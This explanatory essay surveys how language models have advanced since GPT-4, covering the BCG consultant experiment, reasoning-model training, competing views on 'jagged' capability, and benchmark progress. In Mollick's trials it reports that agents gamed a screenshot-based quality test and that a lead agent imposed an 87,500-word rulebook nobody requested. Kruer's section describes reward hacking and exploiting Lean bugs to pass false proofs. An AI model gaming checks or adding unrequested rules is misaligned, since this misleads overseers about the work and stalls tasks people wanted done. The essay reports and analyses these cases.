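# How far language models have advanced since GPT-4, and where they fail now

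## GPT-4 in 2023 and the idea of a jagged frontier

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Companies train these programs on very large collections of documents, which enables them to answer questions, draft letters, translate and write computer code. A frontier model is one of the most capable language models available at a given date. Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026) point out in *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* that the term describes a model's rank, not a separate kind of AI. Rankings can change quickly. In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, the software developer Willison (2026) counted five changes of "best" model around November 2025, judging mostly by general impression.

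In March 2023 the frontier model was GPT-4, from the American company OpenAI. It is a natural starting point for measuring later progress because it did some expert work well but failed at other work that looked no harder.

### How GPT-4 worked and how people used it

OpenAI trained GPT-4 in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learned to predict the next word in public and licensed text. In the second, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judged the model's answers and the training pushed it towards the ones they preferred. The second stage made the model follow instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that the model did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions, on average, before and after this stage, so nearly all of its exam ability came from predicting text.

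People mostly used GPT-4 by chatting with it. Subscribers had access through ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat service, under a usage cap, and developers joined a waiting list to connect their own software. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-4*, describes a model that could take in images, but customers could at first send it only text. The standard version could handle 8,192 tokens (word fragments) at a time, or roughly a dozen pages. It had little information about events after September 2021 and did not learn from its conversations. OpenAI had not trained it to write out its reasoning before answering, but users could ask it to, as OpenAI's testers did when they gave it school mathematics. Afridi and colleagues note that the public made little use of tools such as web search with it.

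GPT-4's exam results were very uneven. It scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam and around the 99th percentile on the verbal part of the GRE, the American graduate school admissions test. On the high-school Advanced Placement exam in English literature, it scored between the 8th and 22nd percentiles, and its rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site, was below the 5th percentile. It scored 60 points out of 150 on a mathematics contest for older school pupils, but only 30 out of 150 on the version for younger ones. Some results did follow human difficulty. On the programming practice site Leetcode, it solved 31 of 41 easy problems, 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones. But nobody could have predicted the full set of results from what people find hard, and OpenAI warned of "simple reasoning errors which do not seem to comport with competence" elsewhere.

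### What benchmarks can and cannot measure

Much of the evidence on progress since then comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. MMLU, one that OpenAI used, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. GPT-4 answered 86.4% correctly, and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, answered 70.0% correctly.

Benchmark scores are hard to compare over time partly because of contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which means that a good score may partly reflect memory. OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench, a collection of language tasks, had accidentally been included in GPT-4's training data, and left that benchmark out of its results. The training data also contained a minority of the exam questions used to test GPT-4, so OpenAI scored each exam with and without them and reported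 the lower score. OpenAI deliberately trained GPT-4 on some of the practice questions from GSM-8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and marked the resulting score of 92.0% with an asterisk.

A benchmark is saturated when top models score so high that it no longer separates them. GPT-4 was close to saturating the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, with a score of 96.3%. Later models could improve on that score by less than four points, so later progress has to be measured on other tests.

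Even a clean, unsaturated benchmark doesn't measure how a skilled person's work changes when they can use the model, which an employer would want to know. A team from Harvard, Wharton, Warwick and MIT tested this in the spring of 2023 with the help of the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a global management consulting firm.

### The Boston Consulting Group experiment

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 758 BCG consultants, about 7% of the firm's consultants at their level. They had reason to try hard, since taking part properly counted towards their annual bonuses and the top fifth received extra recognition. The researchers assigned 385 consultants to one set of tasks and 373 to another. Everyone first did a similar task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned each consultant to one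 of three conditions: no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to write prompts.

The first group worked for a fictional shoe company. They had 90 minutes for 18 tasks that ran from first idea to market launch, including thinking up at least ten shoes for a neglected sport or market, picking the best, dividing the market into segments, and writing slogans, a press release and a memo to motivate employees. An executive at a large footwear company confirmed that this was roughly how his industry did it. The team had chosen tasks that GPT-4 could handle, and the consultants who had it did better on every measure. They finished 12.2% more of the tasks and worked 25.1% faster.

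The reported quality gain differs between versions of the paper. The 2023 working paper reported gains of 38% for GPT-4 alone and 42.5% for GPT-4 with the overview, the source of the often-repeated figure of 40%. The journal version, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), used three graders per answer instead of two and reported gains of 29.9% and 33.9%, or about 32% on average. The team also had footwear designers regrade the answers, and their marks imply gains of about 36% and 39%. When designers rated only the creativity of single shoe ideas, the gains fell to 11.7% and 14%. The benefit looks solid, but a good part of it may come from how fully people developed and presented their ideas, and less from the ideas themselves.

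How much of this was the consultants' own work? The 2023 paper has a measure for that, which it calls retainment. Take a submitted answer *a* and the GPT-4 reply *r* that most resembles it, and count the character edits *d* that turn one into the other. Then

retainment = 1 − *d* / (length of the longer text)

A value of 1 means an exact copy. The most common average among the consultants was about 0.87, which a person can reach by pasting in the reply and changing a few words. Dell'Acqua and colleagues caution that some consultants may have had the model revise its reply several times before they pasted it. Even so, the text graded in the shoe tasks was largely GPT-4's.

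The second group got a case designed to make GPT-4 fail. The team needed several rounds to find one because GPT-4 kept doing better than they expected. They settled on a problem of the kind BCG uses in job interviews. The chief executive of Kleding, a fictional clothing company, wants to know which of its three brands, for men, women and children, to invest in to increase revenue, and only one is the correct answer. The consultants had a spreadsheet of financial data by brand, a file of interviews with company insiders, and an hour to write a note of 500 to 750 words.

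The table gives the results for both groups, with quality scores from the 2026 version.

| Average result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks finished | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Minutes to reach the last shoe task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Quality of shoe answers (1–10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Right brand chosen in the Kleding case | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Minutes spent on the Kleding case | 38 | 31 | 26 |
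| Coherence of the Kleding note (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the Kleding case, consultants with GPT-4 were on average 19 percentage points less likely to find the right answer than those without it, even though they were free to ignore it. The group with the overview did worst, but the difference between the two GPT-4 groups was statistically significant only at the 10% level.

### Why skilled people could not see the edge

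The spreadsheet looked complete, but on its own it pointed to the wrong brand. The interviews held details that changed what the figures meant, and a careful reader who combined the two reached a different conclusion. Even when a consultant pasted in the instructions, the data and the interview notes, GPT-4 would still reach the wrong conclusion. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that the model handled the surface numbers correctly but missed the insight in the interviews. The hard step was using a remark in an interview to overrule the figures in the spreadsheet.

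The task looked ordinary to the consultants, many of whom had solved similar cases to get hired. The last row of the table shows why the model's answer raised no alarm. Notes written with GPT-4 were more coherent and persuasive than notes written without it, even among consultants who chose the wrong brand. The people grading coherence did not know which brand was right. Readers who treat good prose as a sign of good analysis, which is a fair rule when the writer is a colleague, could not have caught the error that way. Dell'Acqua and colleagues add that the developers gave no guidance on how best to use these systems, so people had to learn by trial and error and from one another.

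Mollick, one of the team, compared the limits of the model's abilities to an invisible castle wall in a blog post, *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier* (2023). Some towers jut out into the countryside, and other stretches of wall fold back towards the keep. Distance from the centre stands for difficulty, and the model can do everything inside the wall but struggles with everything outside it. His example was two small writing tasks that look about equally hard to a person. GPT-4 wrote good sonnets, but when asked for a poem of exactly 50 words it kept producing too many or too few, because it handled text in tokens, not words.

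The jagged frontier is a capability frontier (the boundary between what the best models can and cannot do) that does not follow how difficult tasks are for people. In the Kleding case, GPT-4 helped people argue for a brand but made them worse at choosing one. Choosing the brand may be called a failure edge, a kind of task on which a model fails although it does closely related tasks well.

Mollick explains the drop by saying that people "fell asleep at the wheel". The phrase comes from an earlier experiment by Dell'Acqua, in which recruiters with a high-quality AI grew careless and made worse choices than recruiters with a poorer one or none. The timings in the Kleding case fit this explanation. The poor results of the group given the overview also fit it loosely, since people with that training copied more of GPT-4's text on the shoe tasks than the others did. The 2023 paper suggests that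 the training either taught them to get replies worth copying or raised their trust in the model, but its data cannot distinguish between the two.

The experiment supports narrower conclusions than people sometimes draw from it. The team chose its only task outside the frontier because GPT-4 got it wrong. The 19-point difference therefore measures how capable people were affected when GPT-4 failed, not how often it failed in consulting work. The subjects were also early in their careers and worked for a firm that rewards quality within a deadline more than speed. The team's preregistered plan does not mention a jagged frontier, so that interpretation came after the design. The paper also draws its frontier between tasks where AI help improves people's results and tasks where it harms them, which may differ from the line between what a model can and cannot do alone. A consultant who checked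 the interviews herself could use GPT-4 on the Kleding case and still get it right, and most of the consultants who used it did get it right.

The study tested GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023, but *Organization Science*, a peer-reviewed journal, published it in March 2026, so someone who finds it there may mistake it for news about current AI. The study notes that any given task may move inside the frontier when a new model comes out.

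### How later models differ in kind

The models of 2026 differ from the one the consultants used in training as well as size. Until the start of 2025, companies built language models in much the way OpenAI had built GPT-4, by pre-training followed by tuning on human examples and human preferences. During 2025 they added a major new stage, which the AI developer Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, calls reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The trainers give the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result or a piece of code with tests. The model writes out its working and an answer. The program marks the answer right or wrong, and the training makes the kind of working that led to right answers more likely.

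After many rounds of this training, models learn to break a problem into intermediate calculations and to go back and forth until they have figured it out, according to Karpathy (quoted in Willison, 2025). Nobody programs this in directly. A model trained this way, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, is called a reasoning model. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024, and by the end of 2025 nearly every other major laboratory had them, by Willison's account. GPT-4's second stage of training left its exam scores where they were, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) credits the new reasoning systems with particular improvement in mathematics, coding and science. Part of the gain comes from the extra computing power a model uses when it writes more steps to answer a question.

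The other large change is that models can now act as agents, working over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. In 2023 a consultant read GPT-4's reply and decided what to do next. An agent can open the files, run a calculation, read the error message and try again, and it may work for a long time before a person checks the results. The same international report found agents more capable and reliable than a year earlier, though still prone to basic errors that limit their use. A modest improvement in a model can let agents do many new tasks. Willison (2026) thought that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, were only incrementally better than earlier models but had crossed "an invisible capability line" that put many harder coding problems within reach.

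All this makes comparison with 2023 awkward. Afridi and colleagues describe GPT-5 as a system in which a router sends each request either to a fast model or to one that reasons for longer. Its successor, GPT-5.4, takes in about a million tokens, more than a hundred times what the standard GPT-4 could, and can search the web, search files and operate a computer. Comparing its score with GPT-4's therefore means comparing a system that has many tools with a chat model. That is the right comparison for someone who wants to know what work AI can now do, but it is a poor guide to how much the underlying language model has improved.

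The new training also gives a reason to expect uneven progress. It needs verifiable tasks, whose results can be checked quickly and automatically, such as proofs or code with tests. It helps much less with judgement tasks, such as choosing a research question, where only an expert can assess the quality or it becomes clear only later. Karpathy, whom Dell'Acqua and colleagues quote, expects models to "spike" in ability near the verifiable domains and to stay jagged overall. The consultants' results showed, if anything, the opposite pattern. GPT-4 helped with slogans and memos, which only human graders could properly mark, and failed on the one problem with a right answer. If the new training has done what Karpathy describes, the frontier has changed shape as well as position since 2023.

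### Position and shape

"How much better have the models become?" is therefore two questions, which need different evidence. The first is how far the frontier has moved, and the evidence for that includes tasks that no model could do before but some can now. The second is whether the frontier's shape has become more regular, so that a person could guess from a task's difficulty whether a model will manage it. Answering that requires comparing tasks that people find about equally hard and seeing how widely a model's results vary. A jaggedness index is an attempt to quantify that variation.

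The frontier that Mollick describes as a wall could move outward without becoming any less jagged. According to AAP's press release for the international safety report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions in 2025 but still failed at some tasks that seem simple. A model that solves the Kleding case has moved the frontier at one point, but whether a consultant can trust it with a similar-looking case depends on how jagged the frontier still is.

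## Three views of how far the frontier has moved

People who agree that the models of 2026 can do far more than GPT-4 disagree about how to interpret that progress. Some think that models now do expert work in many fields and that what they lack is mostly taste and a sense of when to stop. Others think progress has been large where a computer can check the answer and much smaller in work that people can use. A third group attributes the unevenness to how companies make the models and expects it to last however good the models become. The three views are partly compatible, and most of their defenders accept some of the others' points.

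### Expert work with lapses of taste

Mollick, one of the researchers behind the BCG experiment, had early access to Claude Fable 5.2, which the American company Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asks whether the model counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a much-disputed term. He takes AGI to mean an AI that matches most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks a person can do on a computer. This excludes physical work, dealing with people, and most actual jobs, which involve more than using a computer. He answers "almost". The model still falls well behind people in important areas, but the gaps are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" (confident statements that a model has made up).

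His account of the gaps has changed. He had already used the phrase "Jagged AGI" in April 2025, for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5. In the passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he described the models as unreliable and said people often needed expertise just to find out where they worked. By late 2026 his complaint was about judgement.

AI companies have put much of their effort into code and video, so he tried the model on other kinds of work. In the task closest to coding, he asked it to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. As far as he could tell, nobody had published instructions. The model read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard and worked out how to colour the keys and read the knob and joystick. It then wrote six games, including one about cracking a safe, and needed no help or second attempt.

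Mollick also asked for a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers which park and water projects local governments were planning, before those projects went out to bid. To produce the first issues, it read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed by this plan from a team of his MBA students. But he stopped before launch, partly because he feared customers would pay for a poor product. The model had assumed that some systems the business needed, which did not yet exist, would be easy to build. It estimated the chance of success at 20% to 40%.

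The trial that best shows the remaining gap was based on a course that the poet W. H. Auden taught at the University of Michigan in 1941, which had 6,000 pages of reading. Mollick wanted a version that was fun and taught people about poetry. The model built a website covering the 35 major works on Auden's list and annotated the poems with what Auden had written about them elsewhere, while other agents checked the wording and compared the claims with the sources. Mollick found no major errors, on his own or with other advanced models, and thought the job would have taken people months.

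The problems were of a different kind. The first version was an accurate but joyless fifteen-week course with tests. When he asked for something beautiful, the model produced a children's game about ringing bells. When he asked why a poem's rhythm or choice of words mattered, it wrote confident interpretations without considering what Auden had said. Each problem took minutes to fix, but the model had not flagged any of them. He admits he sometimes couldn't tell whether the model was weak, his taste was different, or he had failed to say what he wanted.

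Longer projects made the gap more obvious. Mollick had the model write an original research paper on entrepreneurship and lead teams of agents that drew three-dimensional scenes in code. According to 凤凰网's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese news account of the trials, he at first thought the paper was better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student. But the model answered every criticism by adding another analysis and never cut anything, so the paper grew to 182 pages.

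The agents made 328 scenes in two days. The quality was mixed and some ideas recurred (three teams each made a cyclone of animals), so Mollick told the model to stop making new scenes and polish the old ones. It turned "polish" into a test in which a new version had to beat the old one on 12 fixed screenshots, with AI judges voting blind. The teams soon repaired only what the 12 screenshots showed. The lead agent banned this and set stricter rules, and by the next morning there was a rulebook of 84 sections that Mollick had not asked for. Twelve days later it had 204 sections and 87,500 words, and a new scene took nearly a day to approve. Mollick then had the model set up another team as outside consultants. Their report was too long and dense for him to read closely, but output rose from about ten new scenes a day to more than thirty.

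According to 凤凰网, almost every project included critics, checkers or judges, but none of them checked whether the work had become too long, repetitive or dull, so Mollick had to do that himself. He thinks that knowing when your work is not yet good enough is a large part of being an expert, and that AI is especially likely to be uneven at this.

These demonstrations show what the model can do but are weak evidence of how often it would do it. Most of the grades came from one man, although he is a qualified judge of business plans and research papers. Downes (2026), in the short commentary *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls the essay convincing, assuming Mollick is honest, but could not afford to repeat the trials. The model also had help from Mollick, who guided it in the November trials. Without him, the Auden site would have remained a joyless set of web pages. Two months earlier, in *The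 Overhang*, Mollick (2026) had written that the best models could reliably do weeks of human work "when properly guided and harnessed".

Others who follow AI closely have also been surprised by how fast it is moving. Ajeya Cotra forecasts AI progress at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. In January 2026, she predicted the length of software tasks, measured by how long a human expert would take, that the best model would complete with a 50% success rate by the end of the year. By early March, she thought her forecasts were "much too conservative", because a February model had already reached about half the task length she had predicted for the end of the year (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

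Cotra also saw a reason why longer tasks might soon stop being an obstacle. People can't usefully split an hour of debugging among several colleagues, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long project is much easier to divide, and a project of several years has to be divided. So if agents could consistently finish tasks of about 80 hours, some agents might manage others and make progress on projects of almost any size. She doubted that this would fully work, since even people on well-organised projects benefit from understanding the whole. Mollick's examples support both her hope and her doubt, because his agents divided a huge job among 28 teams but then never asked whether the rulebook was still helping. Cotra also thought AI systems remained worse than human researchers at research judgement and creativity, which is close to what Mollick found missing eight months later.

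### Progress where a computer can check the answer

Ramez Naam is a futurist and science fiction writer who foresaw the fall in the cost of solar power. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he questioned the idea that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), he argues that the best-known charts of AI progress rest on tasks that a computer can mark as a success or a failure. Researchers building such tests have to leave out most tasks with vague goals or disputed results, so the tests favour tidy work, even within computer science. Forecasters then extend the line on the chart and conclude that AI will soon complete tasks that take people years.

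Naam compares those charts with data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. He finds models "impressive but also dramatically inferior" to what the forecasts imply. He estimates that the tasks they can dependably do in real work are more than thirty times shorter, and he thinks the gap is growing. METR's own update that month points in a similar direction. It included more open-ended tasks and found models weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

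Naam says the forecasters had to build their models before real-world data existed, and that many of their predictions have been remarkably accurate. He also credits METR for knowing about the problem and working on it. He acknowledges that his own argument uses hardly any data from Anthropic, because the company has not published figures in the same detail. Anthropic made the model in Mollick's trials, so the two essays are largely about different systems. Naam also assesses forecasts, while Mollick assesses what a model can produce, so a forecast can be thirty times too high even if the models it describes can produce an expert-level website about Auden.

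Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, had made a related point in May about Claude Mythos, another Anthropic model. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he grants that Mythos is very good at coding compared with earlier models. He suspects that its methods work best in coding and mathematics, where formal verification can use strict logical rules to confirm that an answer is right.

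In *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, Jay Kruer gives a reason why progress should follow the checkable tasks. Kruer was responding to AI's recent solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Kruer does not dispute the result but argues that we can learn little from it about other work.

Kruer argues that companies have a general method for teaching a model almost any specific task with a clear standard of success, but that the model then does well only on tasks close to those in its training. If the task changes slightly, the model may fail or reward hack, meaning it passes the test without doing the intended task. Kruer thinks the only real cure is a specification exact enough to rule out such shortcuts. Writing one requires knowing both the subject and how to write specifications, and in most fields very few people know both.

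Specifying a task that precisely can also take more work than doing it. Kruer reports, from anecdote, that a typical computer processor project has about three engineers on specification and testing for every one on design. Often nobody can write the full specification in advance, because people find out what they want while building it. The alternative is to review what the model produces, but it produces far more than people can read, and even expert reviewers miss things. Kruer's example is the xz backdoor, malicious code that someone slipped into a widely used piece of free software.

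Pure mathematics avoids nearly all of this. A theorem's statement is already an exact specification, which mathematicians may have examined for decades, and a proof-checking program such as Lean can check the answer. The protection is imperfect, since models have used bugs in Lean to get false proofs accepted. In most other fields, Kruer expects models to remain like a "cracked intern", fast and able but in need of supervision. In his view, models could work alone only at firms where failure does little harm, firms with a few narrow tasks and strict guardrails, and firms that already pay for exact specifications, such as chip designers and drug developers.

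Kruer offers no experiment to show how far a model can get from its training before it fails, and this is the weakest part of the argument. Mollick's results seem to count against it. A site about Auden's teaching and a newsletter on municipal water projects are hardly standard training exercises, although the research, writing and web design they require surely are. The story of the scenes, however, fits Kruer's argument. A loose instruction became a fixed test, the agents learned to beat the test, and the rules needed to stop them grew until they stifled the work. But agents also wrote those rules and later devised the repair. If they can learn to do that well, specifying tasks may take people less work than the post assumes, which would weaken the case for Kruer's pessimism.

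### Unevenness that comes with the method

Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, makes a different case in *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review. She focuses on how strange the failures are. A system that does better than people at advanced mathematics sometimes fails at an elementary-school problem, and one that answers a question perfectly may struggle when somebody rewords it. She writes that such failures "have not gone away as these systems have progressed".

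People who are good at one thing tend to be good at similar things, so we can reasonably expect someone who passes the bar exam to have some competence in legal work it didn't cover. Mitchell argues that we can't make the same inference about language models. Tests designed for people also depend on the candidate not having memorised large portions of the internet. Even a genuine high score may therefore be weak evidence of what else a model can do.

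She says the inconsistency "arguably" comes from the limits of the technology. Language models learn from text that people wrote, while people learn by looking for information, acting on the world and seeing what happens. People also have bodies and care about the consequences of what they do. She argues that if models form an internal picture of the world at all, their peculiar errors show that it is unlike ours. She quotes OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever, who said these models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem fundamental.

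Mitchell credits AI with helping people solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology, and she accepts that it can replace human intelligence in some domains. But she doubts that success at tasks carries over to jobs. A jobholder has to understand how tasks relate to one another and adapt when circumstances change, and benchmark results don't measure that. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them, but ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists.

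But her explanation is hard to test. Every language model since before GPT-4 has learned from text and lacked a body, so those facts cannot explain why one failure disappeared in one release or another appeared in the next. She describes the training after next-word prediction mainly as tuning by human feedback and does not discuss the newer training on verifiable tasks. The language model tests she describes also date from 2025 or earlier, before the models that impressed Mollick.

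Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind deal with the newer training more directly. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, they call jaggedness "a structural property of current architectures and scaling paradigms", meaning that it comes from how companies now design models and make them larger. They cite work from 2013 that found blind spots in neural networks, the kind of program that includes language models. They also cite evidence that large models can have abilities nobody could have predicted from smaller ones, though they note that other researchers attribute those jumps to how the tests were scored. This evidence suggests, but does not establish, that the models of 2026 have to be jagged.

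Later in their paper, Morris and colleagues suggest that training on verifiable rewards may make models more jagged because it pushes them towards the goals that the trainers score. They also suggest that more varied text in pre-training might make models less jagged. They offer both ideas as possibilities for others to test, but the first fits Karpathy's expectation that ability would spike near the verifiable domains.

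They also distinguish a model's floor, its general level of ability across all tasks, from the spikes that rise above it. If both rise but the spikes rise faster, the model gets better at everything and also becomes more jagged. They can therefore accept large advances and still write that the frontier "is, and will likely remain, jagged".

The view held by Mitchell and the DeepMind researchers implies that each release will bring new failures, though neither says so explicitly. Nobody would trust a model with a kind of work it is hopeless at, so it has no failure edge there. The edge appears once the model does part of the work well. No one could have complained that GPT-4 overloaded a project with 204 sections of rules, because no one could have put it in charge of 28 teams.

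Morris and colleagues acknowledge that they may be wrong about the future. Jaggedness could be temporary, and a sufficiently advanced AI might teach itself whatever it was relatively bad at. Their claim allows for this by including the word "current", since future methods may not share the structural properties of today's.

### The objection that people are uneven too

It may seem unfair to make so much of a machine's unevenness when a brilliant surgeon may be unable to manage a budget. Mollick relies on this comparison between machines and people. He remarks that he would have questions for a person, too, who promised him a business that would run on 20 minutes of his attention a month. 凤凰网 reports him as saying of the rulebook that if building a bureaucracy disqualifies an AI from general intelligence, many of us would fail as well.

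Morris and colleagues agree that no single person is equally good at everything, so they define jaggedness relative to a whole population of people, or of experts. They measure how far a model is above or below the human average on each task. A model would count as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses followed the human pattern, or if it beat people by the same margin at everything. It is jagged only if its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from ours.

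Gans (2026) gives a more practical answer in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. People and most technologies are imperfect too, but AI's imperfections are often "local and opaque". A model may answer one question correctly and then give a confident, plausible but wrong answer to a nearly identical one, sometimes only because the wording or format changed slightly. If we know a surgeon is bad with money, we don't ask her to do the accounts, but a user often can't tell in advance which questions a model will get wrong.

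The objection therefore rebuts the claim that a system with gaps cannot be intelligent, but it is much less useful to someone deciding what to delegate. It would be more useful to them if Mollick is right about how the gaps have changed. Managers have seen overlong reports and pointless procedures before and know to look for them, so failures of that kind would make the frontier easier to find even if there were just as many. The Auden site is a reason not to rely on this yet, because few people who could annotate all those poems from Auden's own scholarship would then offer adult readers a bell-ringing game.

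### Where the views part

The most direct disagreement is over whether the old failures have gone. Mollick says simple errors are no longer the main problem, while Mitchell says baffling ones persist. They wrote five months apart about different models, so each may have been right about those models. Testing today's models on tasks that GPT-4 failed would help to settle this, but only if the testers also change the tasks slightly, because Kruer would expect a model to pass a test it had trained on and fail a slightly different one.

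A model that can do a task may not do it every time. Arachne's *AI's Reliability Gap* argues that analysts care more about AI's peak than about its typical performance, and Marcus calls a 50% success rate a low bar. The arithmetic supports them, since a model that succeeds half the time has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in four independent attempts but only a 6% chance of succeeding in all four. The 94% figure is the one that matters to a mathematician with a proof checker, because the checker rejects the failures, while a company that sends the model's work straight to customers has to worry about the 6%.

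Gains in dependability may not carry over to real work, because a model could be dependable at tasks that nobody needs done in isolation. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six recent models, including Fable 5.2, on tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it sets for employees. An earlier argument by Mollick, which Velikov summarises in *The Shape of AI*, offers an answer to such results. Mollick points out that a model may handle 99% of a job and still be unable to finish it because of the last 1%. In a systematic review of medical research, for example, it might be unable to write to researchers for unpublished data. Such a bottleneck looks permanent until somebody removes it, and then the whole job becomes possible at once. On this account, the use of AI in real work could stay well behind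 its abilities for years and then catch up suddenly. Naam's growing gap is compatible with this, so his data can show how useful models are now without ruling out a jump later.

The views also differ on what causes new failures, so they imply different remedies. If Kruer is right about loose specifications, users can reduce the failures by stating more exactly what they want, though this has drawbacks. If training is the cause, as Mitchell and the DeepMind researchers think, better instructions will help only to a limited extent, and the companies will have to change how they train models. Mollick's examples fit either explanation, since he blames his own vague order to "polish" for the start of the rulebook. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes the pattern as easy to observe and hard to explain, because in a large system researchers rarely know which intermediate results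 a task requires or whether the model computes and keeps them.

Finally, they differ on whether the unevenness is shrinking. Mollick treats "Jagged AGI" as a phase and, in the line Downes quotes, wonders "a bit anxiously, how long it will last". Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to endure, although in their own two-task example a newer Gemini model is less jagged than its predecessor. The answer depends heavily on which tasks are compared. The gaps could appear to be closing on a set of school subjects and programming problems, but as wide as ever on a set that included cutting a 182-page paper to a readable length.

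## What became of the tasks GPT-4 failed

Mollick thinks the old failures have gone, but Mitchell doubts it. One way to check is to see how later models did on particular tasks that GPT-4 failed. General lists of weaknesses are less help, because a weakness can persist while becoming much rarer. Afridi and colleagues, who reviewed OpenAI's models from GPT-3 to GPT-5, conclude that made-up statements and sensitivity to prompt wording persisted through every generation. Made-up statements would count as persisting whether they appeared in one answer out of three or one out of three hundred.

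Several groups recorded GPT-4's failures in 2023. OpenAI's own report included the model's poor results in school mathematics contests. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could repair faults in real software. Rein and colleagues wrote GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Valmeekam and colleagues asked GPT-4 for plans to stack blocks in a required order. Two other useful starting points, both from 2024, are the ARC Prize Foundation's results on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles on coloured grids, and early scores on OSWorld, in which a model carries out tasks on a desktop computer.

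Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, covers later results up to early 2026. R&D World (2026) compiled figures that Anthropic published in June for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model but have different safeguards. The blogger thezvi lists more scores from the same release in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The newest grid-puzzle score comes from *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a test of an OpenAI model in September 2026.

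| Task | Early score | Source of early score | Turning point | Recent score | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repairs (SWE-bench) | 1.3%, GPT-4 | Jimenez and colleagues | 80.9% by February 2026 | 95.0%, Claude Fable 5 | Yes |
| Graduate science questions (GPQA) | 39%, GPT-4 | Rein and colleagues | o3 passed the experts' 81.2% in late 2024 | 94%, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Not needed |
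| Grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 5%, GPT-4o | ARC Prize Foundation | o3 passed the 85% target in December 2024 | 92%, GPT-6 Astra | No |
| Contest mathematics | 30 and 60 out of 150, GPT-4 | OpenAI's 2023 report | Gemini Deep Think won Olympiad gold in 2025 | 99.8% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, Mythos 5 | Not needed |
| Desktop computer tasks (OSWorld) | About 12%, best system | Stanford HAI | Several models were past the human score of about 72% by June 2026 | 85.0%, Claude Fable 5 | Yes |
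| Block-stacking plans | About a third, GPT-4 | Valmeekam and colleagues | GPT-5 drew level with a specialised planning program in 2025 | 21 of 45 harder problems, GPT-5 | No |
| The same kind of plans in disguise | Under 5%, GPT-4 | Valmeekam and colleagues | None yet | 12 of 45 harder problems, GPT-5 | No |

In most rows, the older and newer scores do not come from exactly the same test. In mathematics and planning this understates the progress, because the newer problems are much harder. GPT-4 did badly in contests for ordinary school pupils, whereas the newer mathematics score comes from the USA Mathematical Olympiad, which is for the few hundred best pupils and requires full proofs. For software the table probably overstates the progress, because the newer scores come from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that engineers picked as fair. But the choice of problems cannot explain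 a rise from 1% to 95%.

Progress looks slowest on block-stacking, where the 45 problems are hard. LAMA, a dedicated planning program that searches systematically through possible moves, solved only 28 of them. Across eight kinds of planning problem, including transport and routes, GPT-5 solved 205 of 360 and LAMA solved 204.

### How models learned to repair software

Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-bench from about 90,000 proposed changes to 12 popular open-source Python projects. They kept 2,294 in which a programmer had fixed a reported fault and supplied tests that failed before the fix and passed after it. The model is given the report, which averages 195 words, and the code from before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines. It then writes a change without seeing the tests, and succeeds only if they all pass. The programmers' own fixes changed about 33 lines on average, so much of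 the work is finding where to make the change.

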